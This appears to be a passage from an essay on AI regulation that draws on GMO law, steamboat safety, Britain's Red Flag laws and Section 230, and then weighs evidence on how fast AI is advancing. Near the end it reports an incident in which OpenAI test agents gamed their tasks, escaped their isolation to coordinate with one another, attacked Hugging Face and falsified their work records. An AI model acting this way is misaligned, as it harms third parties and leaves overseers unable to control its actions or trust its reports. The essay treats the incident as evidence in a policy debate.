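The main environmental danger is that weeds evolve resistance when farmers spray the same herbicide year after year, and this has little to do with how breeders make the plant. More than 160 weed species are known to resist the group of herbicides that includes the imidazolinones, compared with about 60 for glyphosate. Farmers used that group on ordinary crops long before Clearfield, so the figures don't measure the effect of tolerant crops. But they give no reason to think that weeds are less of a problem when breeders create tolerance with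 a chemical instead of a transferred gene.

### Safety evidence and approvals

In 2010 the European Commission reviewed more than 130 EU-funded research projects spanning 25 years and concluded that genetically modified plants were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred ones. The U.S. National Academies reached a similar conclusion about food in 2016. They found no pattern of disease that distinguished North America, where people had eaten engineered crops since the 1990s, from Western Europe, where they had eaten few. That comparison could miss a small effect, but it makes a large one unlikely.

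Particular plants can still be dangerous. In the 1990s a company put a Brazil nut gene into soybeans, then abandoned the project when tests showed that the soybeans contained a Brazil nut allergen. In 1970 growers had to withdraw the Lenape potato, a conventionally bred variety, because it contained too much of a natural toxin. Both cases are reasons to test plants for specific hazards, regardless of how the plants were produced.

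Engineered varieties now cover more than 90 percent of the American land planted with corn, soybeans and cotton. European farmers grow only one engineered crop, an insect-resistant corn that the EU approved in 1998, and they grow it mostly in Spain. But the EU has authorized dozens of engineered crops for import, largely as animal feed.

The legal trigger explains only part of this difference. European governments blocked new approvals from 1998 to 2004, and a World Trade Organization panel later found that this had caused undue delay. Since 2015 the EU has let member states ban cultivation for reasons other than safety, and more than half have done so in all or part of their territory. A product-based law would have faced much of the same public opposition.

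### Changing the method to avoid the rule

In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) cite European GMO law as a warning for AI. They argue that seed producers responded to the law by turning to chemical and radiation mutagenesis, which may be at least as risky as gene transfer. They borrow the legal scholar Dan Burk's term "perverse innovations" for products that comply with the text of a rule but defeat its purpose.

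The effect of this incentive is hard to measure because some seed companies would have used mutagenesis under any law. Breeders had used it for decades before the directive, and grocers sell red grapefruit that came from irradiated plants. In a 2008 study of rice, Rita Batista and colleagues found that radiation altered the activity of more genes than gene transfer did. Such changes are often harmless, so this is evidence about how much each method disturbs a plant, but not about how often it causes injuries.

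American companies found a way to avoid US biotechnology rules. Scotts, a lawn-care company, used a device that shoots DNA into cells to make a glyphosate-tolerant grass with no DNA from plant pests. In 2011 the USDA said it had no authority to review the grass under those rules. The grass still deserved attention, because grass pollen can travel far and weedy grasses that survive glyphosate are hard to kill.

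### The 2018 ruling on gene editing

Gene editing made the European distinction harder to defend. Tools such as CRISPR, introduced in 2012, can change DNA at a chosen place and need not leave foreign DNA in the plant. French farming and environmental groups asked their government to ban herbicide-tolerant rapeseed made by traditional mutagenesis, according to Nexus Security's *Is the recent ruling by the CJEU indicative of an irrational fear*. When the government refused, they sued, and the French judges asked the EU's highest court whether the exemption also covered newer methods.

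In January 2018, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-528/16* (2018) treated mutagenesis as exempt in principle from the directive. The judges disagreed that July. The court's *Judgment in Case C-528/16 Confédération paysanne and Others v Premier ministre* (2018) held that all mutagenesis produces GMOs and that only methods with a long safety record are exempt. Gene editing had no such record, so a breeder who used CRISPR to change one letter of DNA needed full authorization, even though breeders could use radiation to cause thousands of random mutations without it.

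The judges had a reasonable argument. A safety record is evidence, and they pointed out that the new methods could produce modified varieties much faster and in much larger numbers. They were also interpreting a 2001 text that explicitly mentioned the safety record. The weakness was in the law, which gave a new method no way to earn an exemption without new legislation.

Inspectors also could not reliably enforce the distinction. The American company Cibus advertised a herbicide-tolerant canola as gene-edited. After researchers published a test for it in 2020, the company said the key mutation had arisen by chance in laboratory culture. The DNA sequence is the same either way, so no test of the plant can determine its legal status.

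### The law of 2026

The EU relaxed its rules on June 17, 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Plants Obtained by Certain New Genomic Techniques and Their Products* (2026) divides gene-edited plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, and the law exempts them from the GMO rules once officials have verified that they qualify. Each edit may insert or replace at most 20 letters of DNA, or delete any number, and the part of a gene that codes for a protein may contain at most three edits. Longer insertions qualify if the DNA comes from plants that breeders could cross with the crop and generally does not interrupt an existing gene. A plant may have at most 20 edits per copy of its genome, so bread wheat, with six copies, may have three times as many as a tomato, with two.

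All other gene-edited plants fall into category 2 and still need authorization, though regulators may ask for less data when the change is simple. Plants with genes from species they could not interbreed with stay under the old law.

The numerical limits describe what ordinary breeding can achieve and are a poor measure of danger. Changing a single DNA letter can make rapeseed tolerate an imidazolinone herbicide. Lawmakers therefore excluded herbicide tolerance and the production of known insecticides from category 1. They explained that herbicide-tolerant crops can lead to resistant weeds "regardless of the breeding technique". Yet a breeder who produces the same tolerance with a mutagenic chemical remains exempt from GMO law. The new rules are closer to a product-based system, but the regulation of this trait still depends on the breeding method.

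Critics dislike the reform for other reasons. EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) carried a statement accusing lawmakers of abolishing minimum rights for consumers, breeders and the food sector. Category 1 seed must be labelled, but food made from it need not be. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) points to remaining limits, such as the ban on gene-edited plants in organic farming and the lack of a similar route for farm animals and microorganisms. England has similar rules for gene-edited plants, according to Defra's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026), and England's 2023 act also provides a framework for animals.

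The regulation entered into force on July 16, 2026, but most of it will apply only from July 17, 2028. Until then, according to the European Commission, gene-edited plants remain under the old GMO rules.

### The price of a rule that cannot loosen

The burden of early rules on a conjectured risk can stay small if officials loosen them as evidence arrives, but it can be large if the rules apply permanently to a method. The NIH relaxed containment for the most common experiments within four years of issuing its guidelines. European plant breeders will have waited ten years from the court's ruling for an exemption based on the changes they make to a plant.

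Nobody knows exactly what Europe lost by restricting engineered crops. In 2014 Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies and found that these crops had raised yields by 22 percent on average and reduced pesticide use by 37 percent. The gains were larger for insect-resistant crops and in developing countries, so European farmers would probably have gained less than the average.

For AI, the NIH guidelines are a better model than the European directive, but they depended on conditions that AI regulators lack. Frontier developers rely mainly on private money, so a government can't bind them through research grants. It would have to pass a statute that lets an agency revise the details, or attach conditions to its own purchases. Evidence is also harder to gather. Biologists could study a feared hazard in K-12, a strain of E. coli that could barely survive outside the laboratory. Testers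 can study hacking by AI systems in a closed network, although OpenAI's agents got out of the one they were in. Nobody has an equally safe stand-in for a future system that might escape human control.

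## Technology-neutral rules and earlier general-purpose technologies

European law treats two herbicide-tolerant rapeseed plants differently because breeders used different methods to make them. A technology-neutral rule would avoid this by addressing a use or a harm regardless of the technology involved. Many critics of AI-specific laws recommend neutral rules, but people mean several things by neutrality, and lawmakers regulating steam, motor vehicles and the internet seldom achieved all of them at once.

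### Three meanings of neutrality

Neutrality can mean applying the same rule to the same harm. American law, for example, bans unfair and deceptive business practices whether a company deceives customers by letter or by chatbot. Maxwell and Bourreau (2015) point out in *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can apply this ban to new technologies without worrying about the limits of its powers.

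Neutrality can also mean not favoring one technique over another. A performance standard, such as a limit on a car's exhaust fumes, lets engineers choose how to meet it, while a design standard, such as a requirement to use a particular filter, does not. The EU adopted this kind of neutrality for telecommunications in 2002. Kamecke and Koerber (2008) explain that it leaves the market to decide which technologies succeed. Governments sometimes depart from it deliberately, as European regulators did when they imposed the GSM standard for mobile phones to create a single market for handsets.

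In a third sense, a law is neutral if its wording survives technical change. A law about electronic messages will outlast one about fax machines. Durable wording doesn't guarantee equal treatment. A statute on crimes committed with "any computer" could last for a century and still punish a fraud on a computer more severely than the same fraud on paper. Reed (2007) observed in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* that people who recommend neutrality use the word in several different senses.

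### The case for general law

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that courts can usually apply old principles to new machines. In a 1983 Georgia case, a telephone company misprinted a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". Nobody had composed the insult, but a company can be liable for libel if it carelessly publishes one. Dickinson would treat a chatbot's false accusations the same way, holding the developer liable if a defective design caused them or if the developer learned of them and failed to correct them.

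Technology-neutral rules give victims the same protection whatever machine hurt them. They also leave fewer loopholes, because a company can't escape a rule about harm by switching techniques. Scotts escaped American biotechnology rules that depended on the technique used by changing how it engineered its grass.

Dickinson's main example of a technology-specific law that aged badly is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Congress passed it in 1986 to punish people who broke into sensitive computers, and ten years later extended it to practically every machine on the internet. The law covered anyone who "exceeds authorized access", so once every office had computers, prosecutors could argue that employees committed a federal crime when they broke company policy by checking personal email. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in 2021, in the case of a police officer who had searched a license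 plate database for private reasons.

Vague wording caused much of this trouble, and a general statute can be vague too. But a rule triggered by the use of a computer affected few people in 1986 and almost everyone by 2021, although its key phrase stayed the same. A rule triggered by the use of AI would likewise reach more people as AI spread through ordinary software.

### What neutral rules miss

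Broad rules can leave companies unsure how to comply. A small firm can easily tell whether it has installed a required part, but may not know which equipment would meet a performance standard. Regulators also find performance standards harder to check. Maxwell and Bourreau generally favor these standards, but accept that they may be unsuitable where compliance is hard to verify and the danger is great, as in nuclear plants. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) suggests a compromise in which the statute sets broad principles and regulators add detailed guidelines that they can amend more easily.

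General law also tends to act late, because it relies heavily on lawsuits after an injury. Dickinson concedes that it may be impossible to identify the fault when a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there. He says courts could presume negligence, as they do when a barrel falls out of a warehouse window, or hold the manufacturer liable without proof of fault. Either rule would help an injured pedestrian, but not the victims of a harm too large for the manufacturer to pay for.

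ICLE, a research center that favors relying on existing law, replies that waiting gives regulators better evidence. Its model is a 2004 law on private spaceflight, under which the government licensed launches but could not yet write most rules to protect passengers. Congress set that restriction to end in 2012 but has repeatedly extended it, so a temporary delay can last a long time. Space tourists also have to accept the risks in writing, but a person hurt by someone else's AI system may never have agreed to any risk.

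Some harms fall outside every existing rule. Many American laws against sharing intimate images covered only real photographs, so they did not apply when someone used AI to make a fake one. Congress closed much of this gap in 2025 by making it a crime to publish real or fake intimate images without consent.

Other rules look neutral only because everyone used the same technology when officials wrote them. An American safety standard requires drivers to work a car's brakes by foot, which makes no sense for a car without a driver. General Motors asked for an exemption from such rules in 2018 and withdrew the request in 2020, having received no decision. ICLE therefore wants agencies to search their rules for assumptions about human operators. So even people who prefer general law may need officials to study a particular technology and rewrite rules for it.

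Durable rules also have a political drawback. The legal scholar Paul Ohm has defended technology-specific surveillance laws on the grounds that they go out of date, which forces legislators to decide again how much power the police should have.

### Steamboats: from vague duties to expert inspectors

Steam engines drove factories, trains and ships, but Congress first regulated them only in steamboats. On April 25, 1838, the boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed about 150 people. Congress passed its first steamboat safety law that July.

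The U.S. Congress's *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* required boiler inspections every six months on steam vessels. Local federal judges appointed the inspectors, and the owner paid each of them five dollars per inspection. An inspector had to state whether the boilers were "sound and fit for use", but the Act did not define those words or prescribe a test. But if a boiler burst, courts had to presume negligence until the owner showed otherwise. Dickinson suggests a similar presumption for some AI accidents. Crew members whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years of hard labor. The Act also required yearly hull inspections, signal lights at night and, on vessels at sea or on the large northern lakes, lifeboats and fire hoses.

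Boilers kept exploding, and in 1852 the U.S. Congress replaced vague duties with technical ones. Inspectors had to test boilers with water at one and a half times their working pressure, and engineers and pilots needed licenses. Congress also barred officials from licensing a passenger steamer until it complied. Nine federal supervisors oversaw the local inspectors.

Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, estimated how often boilers exploded on the western rivers for each mile that a passenger or crew member traveled. Averaging their yearly figures for the five years before and after each law took effect gives these rates:

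| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1833–1837, before the first law | 22.5 | 221 |
| 1839–1843, after the first law | 10.1 | 83 |
| 1848–1852, before the second law | 8.2 | 105 |
| 1853–1857, after the second law | 2.4 | 19 |

Explosions became rarer after both laws, but they had also halved between the late 1820s and the mid-1830s, when there was no federal law. In a statistical analysis, Langlois and colleagues found that the 1852 law had a dramatic initial effect and the 1838 law had none. Progress was slow in the 1840s, so the later drop is hard to explain as a continuation of the old trend. But better equipment probably contributed. Just before 1852, many boats acquired pumps that kept water flowing to the boilers while they were docked, when most explosions happened.

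Langlois and colleagues suspect that federal research saved more lives than federal rules. In the 1830s the government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to study explosions, and its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry. They disproved the popular theory that water inside a boiler turned into explosive hydrogen. But only 500 separate copies of their report appeared, and few people on the rivers knew of it until the Patent Office distributed long extracts in 1849.

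Detailed rules created a new risk that officials would pick the wrong device. The Treasury introduced a patented "safety guard" for boilers after 1852. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt 2008) treats it as a failure that turned working engineers against the inspection service. A performance standard would have let the engineers use a different device.

The 1852 law also depended on the people who enforced it. In April 1865 a boiler exploded on the *Sultana*, which had a legal capacity of 376 but was carrying more than 2,000 people, mostly Union soldiers released from Confederate prisons. Estimates of the dead range from about 1,100 to 1,800. The crew had left port with a hastily patched boiler, and army officers had crowded the soldiers aboard.

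In 1871 Congress created a central steamboat inspection service that could write national rules, license captains as well as engineers, and limit the number of passengers. The service could revise technical details without waiting for Congress. But central expertise did not guarantee careful inspections. In 1904 the *General Slocum* burned in New York, killing about 1,000 people, a few weeks after inspectors had approved its rotten life jackets.

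The rule on signal lights did not prevent every collision. Scientific American reported that collisions killed 308 people on American steamboats in 1860, most of them on a single ship, while explosions killed at least 80. Steamboat law did not cover boilers on land. After an explosion at a Massachusetts shoe factory killed 58 people in 1905, the state adopted detailed boiler rules, and in 1915 American mechanical engineers published a code that many other states later adopted. A defective boiler can explode on a ship or in a factory, so it made sense to regulate the boiler itself.

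Congress protected railroad workers partly by regulating hardware. In 1893 it required couplers that locked on impact, so that workers no longer had to step between the cars to connect them. The rule was neutral about technique, since any design that met this requirement was legal. This complicates the argument in Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* that effective regulation addresses a technology's effects. Brookings gives the example of railroads, where governments regulated rates and worker safety rather than tracks and switches.

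### Britain's Red Flag laws

The Locomotive Act of 1865 limited self-propelled vehicles on British roads to four miles an hour, and to two in towns. Each needed a crew of at least three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Parliament wrote the rule for steam-powered engines weighing as much as 14 tons. These engines had already caused fatal accidents, so the danger was not hypothetical. Railways and horse-drawn carriage businesses also wanted to hold back a competitor. AEI's *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024) presents the flag as a response to the motor car, but Karl Benz patented his car two decades after the Act.

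Parliament dropped the flag in 1878 but kept the walking attendant and the speed limits. Because the law defined a locomotive by how it moved, it applied equally to a heavy steam engine and a light car with good brakes. The wording still applied after the petrol engine was invented, and that made it harmful. Durable wording is an advantage only if the rule still fits the danger. In 1896 Parliament exempted light vehicles and raised their speed limit to 14 miles an hour.

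These laws made a car almost useless on British roads during the decade when French and German firms began selling cars, and many writers blame them for Britain's late start in making cars. The lasting damage to the industry is less clear, since by 1913 Britain was making more cars than Germany. The greater loss, though impossible to measure, may have been the steam road vehicles that engineers never developed between 1865 and 1896.

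AEI's better point is that regulators tend to base precautions on dangers they already know. In 1865 those dangers included frightened and runaway horses. A rule about any vehicle's behavior on the road, such as a speed limit based on weight and stopping distance, would have let engineers qualify for higher speeds by building better brakes.

Parliament later made the opposite mistake when it abolished the speed limit for cars in 1930. In 1934, 7,343 people died on British roads, more than four times the annual number in recent years, although there were far fewer vehicles. In 1935 Britain introduced a 30 mph limit in built-up areas and a compulsory driving test. These rules regulated how people used cars.

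### The internet of the 1990s

The Clinton White House's 1997 *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce* aimed to preserve the internet as a "non-regulatory medium". It called for private companies to lead and for governments to act only where necessary, for example against fraud. It warned that regulations, especially technology-specific ones, would probably be outdated by the time they took effect.

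Yet it also said governments should recognize the internet's "unique qualities", and some of its proposals were a form of internet exceptionalism that favored online business. It called for no tariffs on anything delivered over the internet, so a country could tax an imported album on a disc but not the same album as a download.

Congress had already gone further in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. The year before, a New York court had ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because it screened what users wrote. CompuServe, another service, had earlier escaped liability because it didn't screen posts. Companies therefore had a reason not to moderate. Section 230 removed that reason by saying that a website is not treated as the publisher of what other people post, and by protecting websites that remove offensive material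 in good faith. It left some laws in place, including federal criminal law and copyright.

A newspaper that prints a defamatory letter from a reader can be liable for it, but a website that carries the same letter generally is not. Section 230 creates this difference by addressing a use, the publication of other people's words, only when it happens online. The main justification is scale, since an editor can read every letter but a site with millions of users cannot read every post. That justification is weaker once someone has complained to the site about a particular post, but courts have held since 1997 that the protection still applies.

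Supporters credit this approach with the success of American internet companies. Dickinson quotes Maureen Ohlhausen, then a member of the FTC, who attributed the internet's huge benefits to entrepreneurs' freedom to experiment. But the United States also had a large market, plentiful investment and a network that the government had helped to create, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the law. In copyright, a 1998 statute protects websites from claims only if they remove infringing material when the owner complains, and YouTube still grew enormously under that rule. Sites of this kind probably needed some protection, but they may not have needed it for material they left up after a complaint.

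Critics of Section 230 point to victims such as a man who sued the dating app Grindr after a former boyfriend used fake profiles to send more than 1,000 strangers to his home and workplace. He said the company had ignored repeated complaints, but the courts dismissed the case, mainly because of Section 230.

Narrowing the liability shield has had drawbacks too. In 2018 Congress removed it for some claims involving sex trafficking and created a new criminal offense. Craigslist responded by closing its whole personal ads section. Three years later, Congress's auditors found that prosecutors had used the new offense only once. Websites had removed lawful speech to avoid liability, with little sign of more convictions.

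### Why general-purpose AI strains both approaches

A program that ranks job applicants and one that scores borrowers raise similar questions about bias and about whether a rejected person can get an explanation, so lawmakers can write one set of rules for both. Wang and colleagues argue that this approach does not work for general-purpose models. The same model can write a children's story, draft a contract and produce computer code. Parents worry about unsuitable material, lawyers about invented court cases, and software companies about security holes.

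A rule aimed at the model has to ignore these details because it applies to every use. Lawmakers can regulate only what all the uses share, mainly technical properties such as the model's size or the computation used to train it. Wang and colleagues describe the resulting rules as "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

Technical proxies of this kind are also poor measures of danger. A computation threshold could cover a harmless climate model and miss a program that spreads misinformation using little computation. Developers can improve a model after its initial training without much more computation, so a model below the threshold may become as capable as one above it. Testing a model on its own has a similar weakness, because the model's behavior depends on the instructions, extra training and software that other companies add.

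These are good reasons to put most rules on uses, but neutral rules about uses have problems too, because several companies share responsibility for the result. Suppose a clinic buys a medical chatbot from a start-up, which built it by retraining a large developer's model. The developer did not foresee this use, and the clinic can't inspect the model. Courts don't usually hold telephone makers responsible for crimes that people plan by phone. They hold the supplier of a component liable mainly if the part was defective or the supplier helped to build it into the product. Wang and colleagues point out that retraining changes the component itself, so a court may not be able to separate the developer's contribution from the start-up's. Each company could blame the others, and a lawsuit would be slow and expensive.

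Older rules can also require information that isn't available for a general-purpose model. A New Mexico bill would have required disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an AI system's outputs. A lender can list the factors in a credit score, such as income and missed payments, but no comparable list exists for a model trained on a large part of the internet.

### Dangers that arise before any particular use

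Some dangers come from the model itself, just as the danger of an explosion came from the boiler. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a rule about how customers use a finished product would not have applied. Thieves can steal a model's weights before its developer has sold access to it. A model that can help people make a biological weapon can do so whether the customer is a bank or a school.

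Rules on uses also protect badly against an attacker who needs only one company to fail. Suppose 1,000 companies offer services based on the same dangerous model, and each has a 1 percent chance of failing to block requests for help with a weapon. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one company fails is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99 percent. That one failure could endanger everybody, whereas an employer that carelessly uses a biased hiring program harms its own applicants. It is much safer for the developer to remove the model's ability to help with weapons, or to block such requests before they reach the model.

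Wang and colleagues partly accept this reply. They would allow rules based on a model's technical properties as a last resort, for severe and plausible risks that neutral rules can't practically address. They also see a case for requiring image generators to block fake intimate pictures of real people, because a user can make such pictures instantly and in large numbers.

The shallowness they criticize comes mostly from trying to control every harm through the model. A rule about one dangerous ability can be narrow and specific, even if the model has thousands of other uses. It can also leave the developer free to choose the safeguard, as Congress left railroads free to choose a coupler. Officials can then use the amount of computation behind a model to help decide whether to test it, without treating that amount as a measure of danger.

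Boilers were easier to test than AI models are. Inspectors could fill a boiler with water, raise the pressure above its working level and see whether it held. A boiler that passed could still wear out, but its owner could not easily turn it into a different machine. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can retrain it and remove its safeguards, so a test of an openly published model has to cover what other people could turn the model into as well as what it does at release.

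## Whether AI differs from earlier general-purpose technologies

Steam, cars and the internet took decades to change society, so lawmakers had time to see what went wrong and correct their rules. They may have less time with AI if it can improve itself, act on its own and cause severe harm within days. People who study AI disagree about how likely this is, though they had much more evidence by late 2026.

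### The case for AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who criticized forecasts of extinction, made the best-known argument for treating AI like earlier technologies in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025. They don't expect AI to be unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal. Their argument has five main steps:

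1. AI does good and harm when people deploy it, not when companies develop it.
2. Deployment takes decades, because companies have to build reliable products, and workers, organizations and laws have to adapt. Better models don't remove these obstacles.
3. People can control AI systems by limiting what the systems are able to do, without first making sure that the systems have the right goals.
4. Governments will therefore usually have time to notice harms and respond.
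5. Restricting models for fear of superintelligence would do serious damage if AI turns out to be normal, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies.

They conclude that governments should aim mainly for resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source. Better-defended computers, for example, are safer from human hackers as well as from AI.

Their main precedent for slow deployment is the electric factory. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk at a machine learning conference that July, Narayanan described how factory owners at first simply replaced steam power with electric power and gained little. The large gains came when they put power wherever a machine needed it and rearranged the whole factory, which took about 40 years. The economic historian Paul David found that in 1899, seventeen years after Thomas Edison opened a power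 station in New York, electric motors drove less than 5 percent of American factory machinery. Narayanan thinks companies will need a couple of decades to reorganize work around AI and have hardly begun.

*AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary*, from the American technology think tank ITIF, stresses AI's continuity with earlier technology. The mathematics of neural networks dates from the 1940s, and recent progress came largely from more data and cheaper computing. ITIF doubts that AI will match the effects of electricity, and does not expect a single moment when everyone agrees that machines have reached general intelligence. But a technology with a long history can still have sudden effects, as the first atomic bomb did after physicists had studied radioactivity for almost 50 years.

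### The case against

The opposing argument starts from the kind of work AI can do:

1. Earlier machines replaced muscle or carried out calculations that people had specified. AI can do a growing share of the thinking, including research on AI.
2. If AI speeds up that research enough, each generation of systems could arrive sooner than the last.
3. AI systems can pursue a goal for days without supervision, sometimes by means their developers did not intend, so they can cause harm before anyone releases them.
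4. Courts and legislatures usually take years to respond to a new harm.
5. A severe harm could therefore occur before institutions respond, so some rules have to be in place beforehand.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes part of this case. It describes a trend toward recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. Anthropic says this has not happened and may never happen, but thinks it could come "sooner than most institutions are prepared for". A company that sells AI has a reason to make it sound powerful, so outside measurements are stronger evidence than its own claims.

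### How fast AI is improving

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long each task takes skilled people. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on November 20 that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

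The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizon of any one model. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But if the people METR tested were systematically faster or slower than others, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

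METR's chart doesn't measure whether AI can replace office workers, although people often share it as a sign that AI may soon replace many of them, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes. Most of the chart's tasks have answers that a computer can check, and developers can train models on such tasks by rewarding correct results. The research group Epoch AI found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not extend to work that is harder to check. METR's November study included some work of that kind. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

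Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such extrapolations with data from inside AI companies. He used METR's trend and other benchmark scores to estimate the length of tasks that AI can complete with 80 percent success. The estimates were 33 times the length in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times that in Google's. He attributes the gap to the messiness of real work. But the internal figures are also rising quickly. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents completed an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March.

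The measurement with the largest implications concerns AI's effect on AI research. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had unusual access to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's work. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the investigators estimated that progress was about twice as fast as before and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check these estimates because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

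In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration in its own safety policy. The policy defines this as progress twice as fast as before, plausibly because of AI. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. She adds that a naive extrapolation with compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year.

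Whether AI's contribution to AI research compounds depends on how quickly that research gets harder. Suppose each generation of AI doubles the amount of research a company can do. If each generation is also 1.5 times as hard to build as the last, it takes three-quarters as long. Starting from 12 months, later generations would take 9 months, then about 7, and even an endless series would take only four years in total. If each generation is three times as hard to build, they would take 12 months, then 18, then 27, so progress would slow even as AI did more and more of the work.

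In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) expects AI to take over AI research sooner than he previously did, but still thinks a runaway acceleration is far from inevitable. Researchers have to test ideas on expensive computers, so a shortage of computing power could hold back even a huge number of AI researchers. The doubling at Anthropic is evidence against economists who expected this limit to apply early, but it doesn't rule out a later one. METR has seen no bottleneck so far, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

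### How fast people are adopting it

Individuals have taken up AI faster than they took up earlier technologies. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 55 percent of American adults under 65 used generative AI by August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT appeared. At a similar stage, about 30 percent used the internet and about 20 percent used personal computers. But workers used AI for only about 6 percent of their working hours.

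One reason for this shallow use is that AI is unreliable. Narayanan's team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy had risen a lot but reliability by only 5 to 10 percentage points. An agent that always completes the same 70 percent of tasks is useful, because an employer can give it only those tasks. But if an agent has a 30 percent chance of failing at any task, someone has to check everything it does.

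Even a reliable agent may not speed up a whole job. Narayanan wrote in September 2026 that AI writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet these companies still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. Engineers also have to decide what to build and take responsibility for the result. Similarly, Anthropic reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, but METR later estimated that the company's overall progress was only twice as fast as before.

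These findings support the prediction that AI will change the economy slowly, but not that all its harms will arrive slowly. In the conversation *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss how the outside world can slow AI's progress. A self-driving car has to fail on real roads to learn from its failures, and people may not want to be test subjects. But an agent that breaks into computers can practice on other computers, and an attacker doesn't have to wait for employers to reorganize.

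### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. *Despots, DSA Fines, and an 'Autonomous' AI Attack* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse such work. Each AI agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve data as proof. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by METR and the research group Redwood Research.

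Starting July 8, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They discovered one another through a shared system for installing software and set up a message board, where about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent became a coordinator and gave others hundreds of assignments.

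Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the required data without doing the tasks. But they wrongly believed that the scoring system would read the records of their work and reject answers obtained by cheating. On July 11 about 700 agents began to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Agents recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but joined in anyway. Some also falsified their own records, and the investigators found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the records they evaluated.

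The attack wound down on July 12, when many of the agents' runs ended. On July 16 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken in, and a few days later OpenAI said the agents were its own. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company replaced the affected credentials, improved its monitoring and informed law enforcement.

The investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to analyze more than a thousand very long records. They did not examine a later breach of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove confidential material, but the investigators said that, except where they noted it, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed.

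The attack is a counterexample to the claim that AI does harm only when people deploy it. OpenAI was still testing the agents, so slow adoption did not protect Hugging Face. The evidence about control is more ambiguous. The agents found each other through a system that nobody had designed to keep them apart, an ordinary security mistake that engineers can fix. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that better barriers would have stopped the attack without changing the agents' goals. But in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their September 2025 restatement, they wrote that this kind of control "doesn't even seem particularly hard". OpenAI, a leading developer, later failed at it during a hacking test, when it had good reason to be careful.

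The agents seem to have been aiming for a passing score rather than lasting freedom from human control, so the attack is weak evidence that AI systems will seek power. It does show that a trivial goal can lead agents to attack an outside company.

### Seven claimed differences

The nearest parallel to AI's speed of improvement is the computer chip. For decades engineers increased the number of transistors on a chip by about 40 percent a year, doubling it about every two years. METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI can complete, grow tenfold a year. Transistors and task lengths are too different for an exact comparison, but both have grown exponentially, so the difference is one of degree. Engineers also used each generation of computers to help design the next. If AI could do all of the design work without people, that would be a difference in kind.

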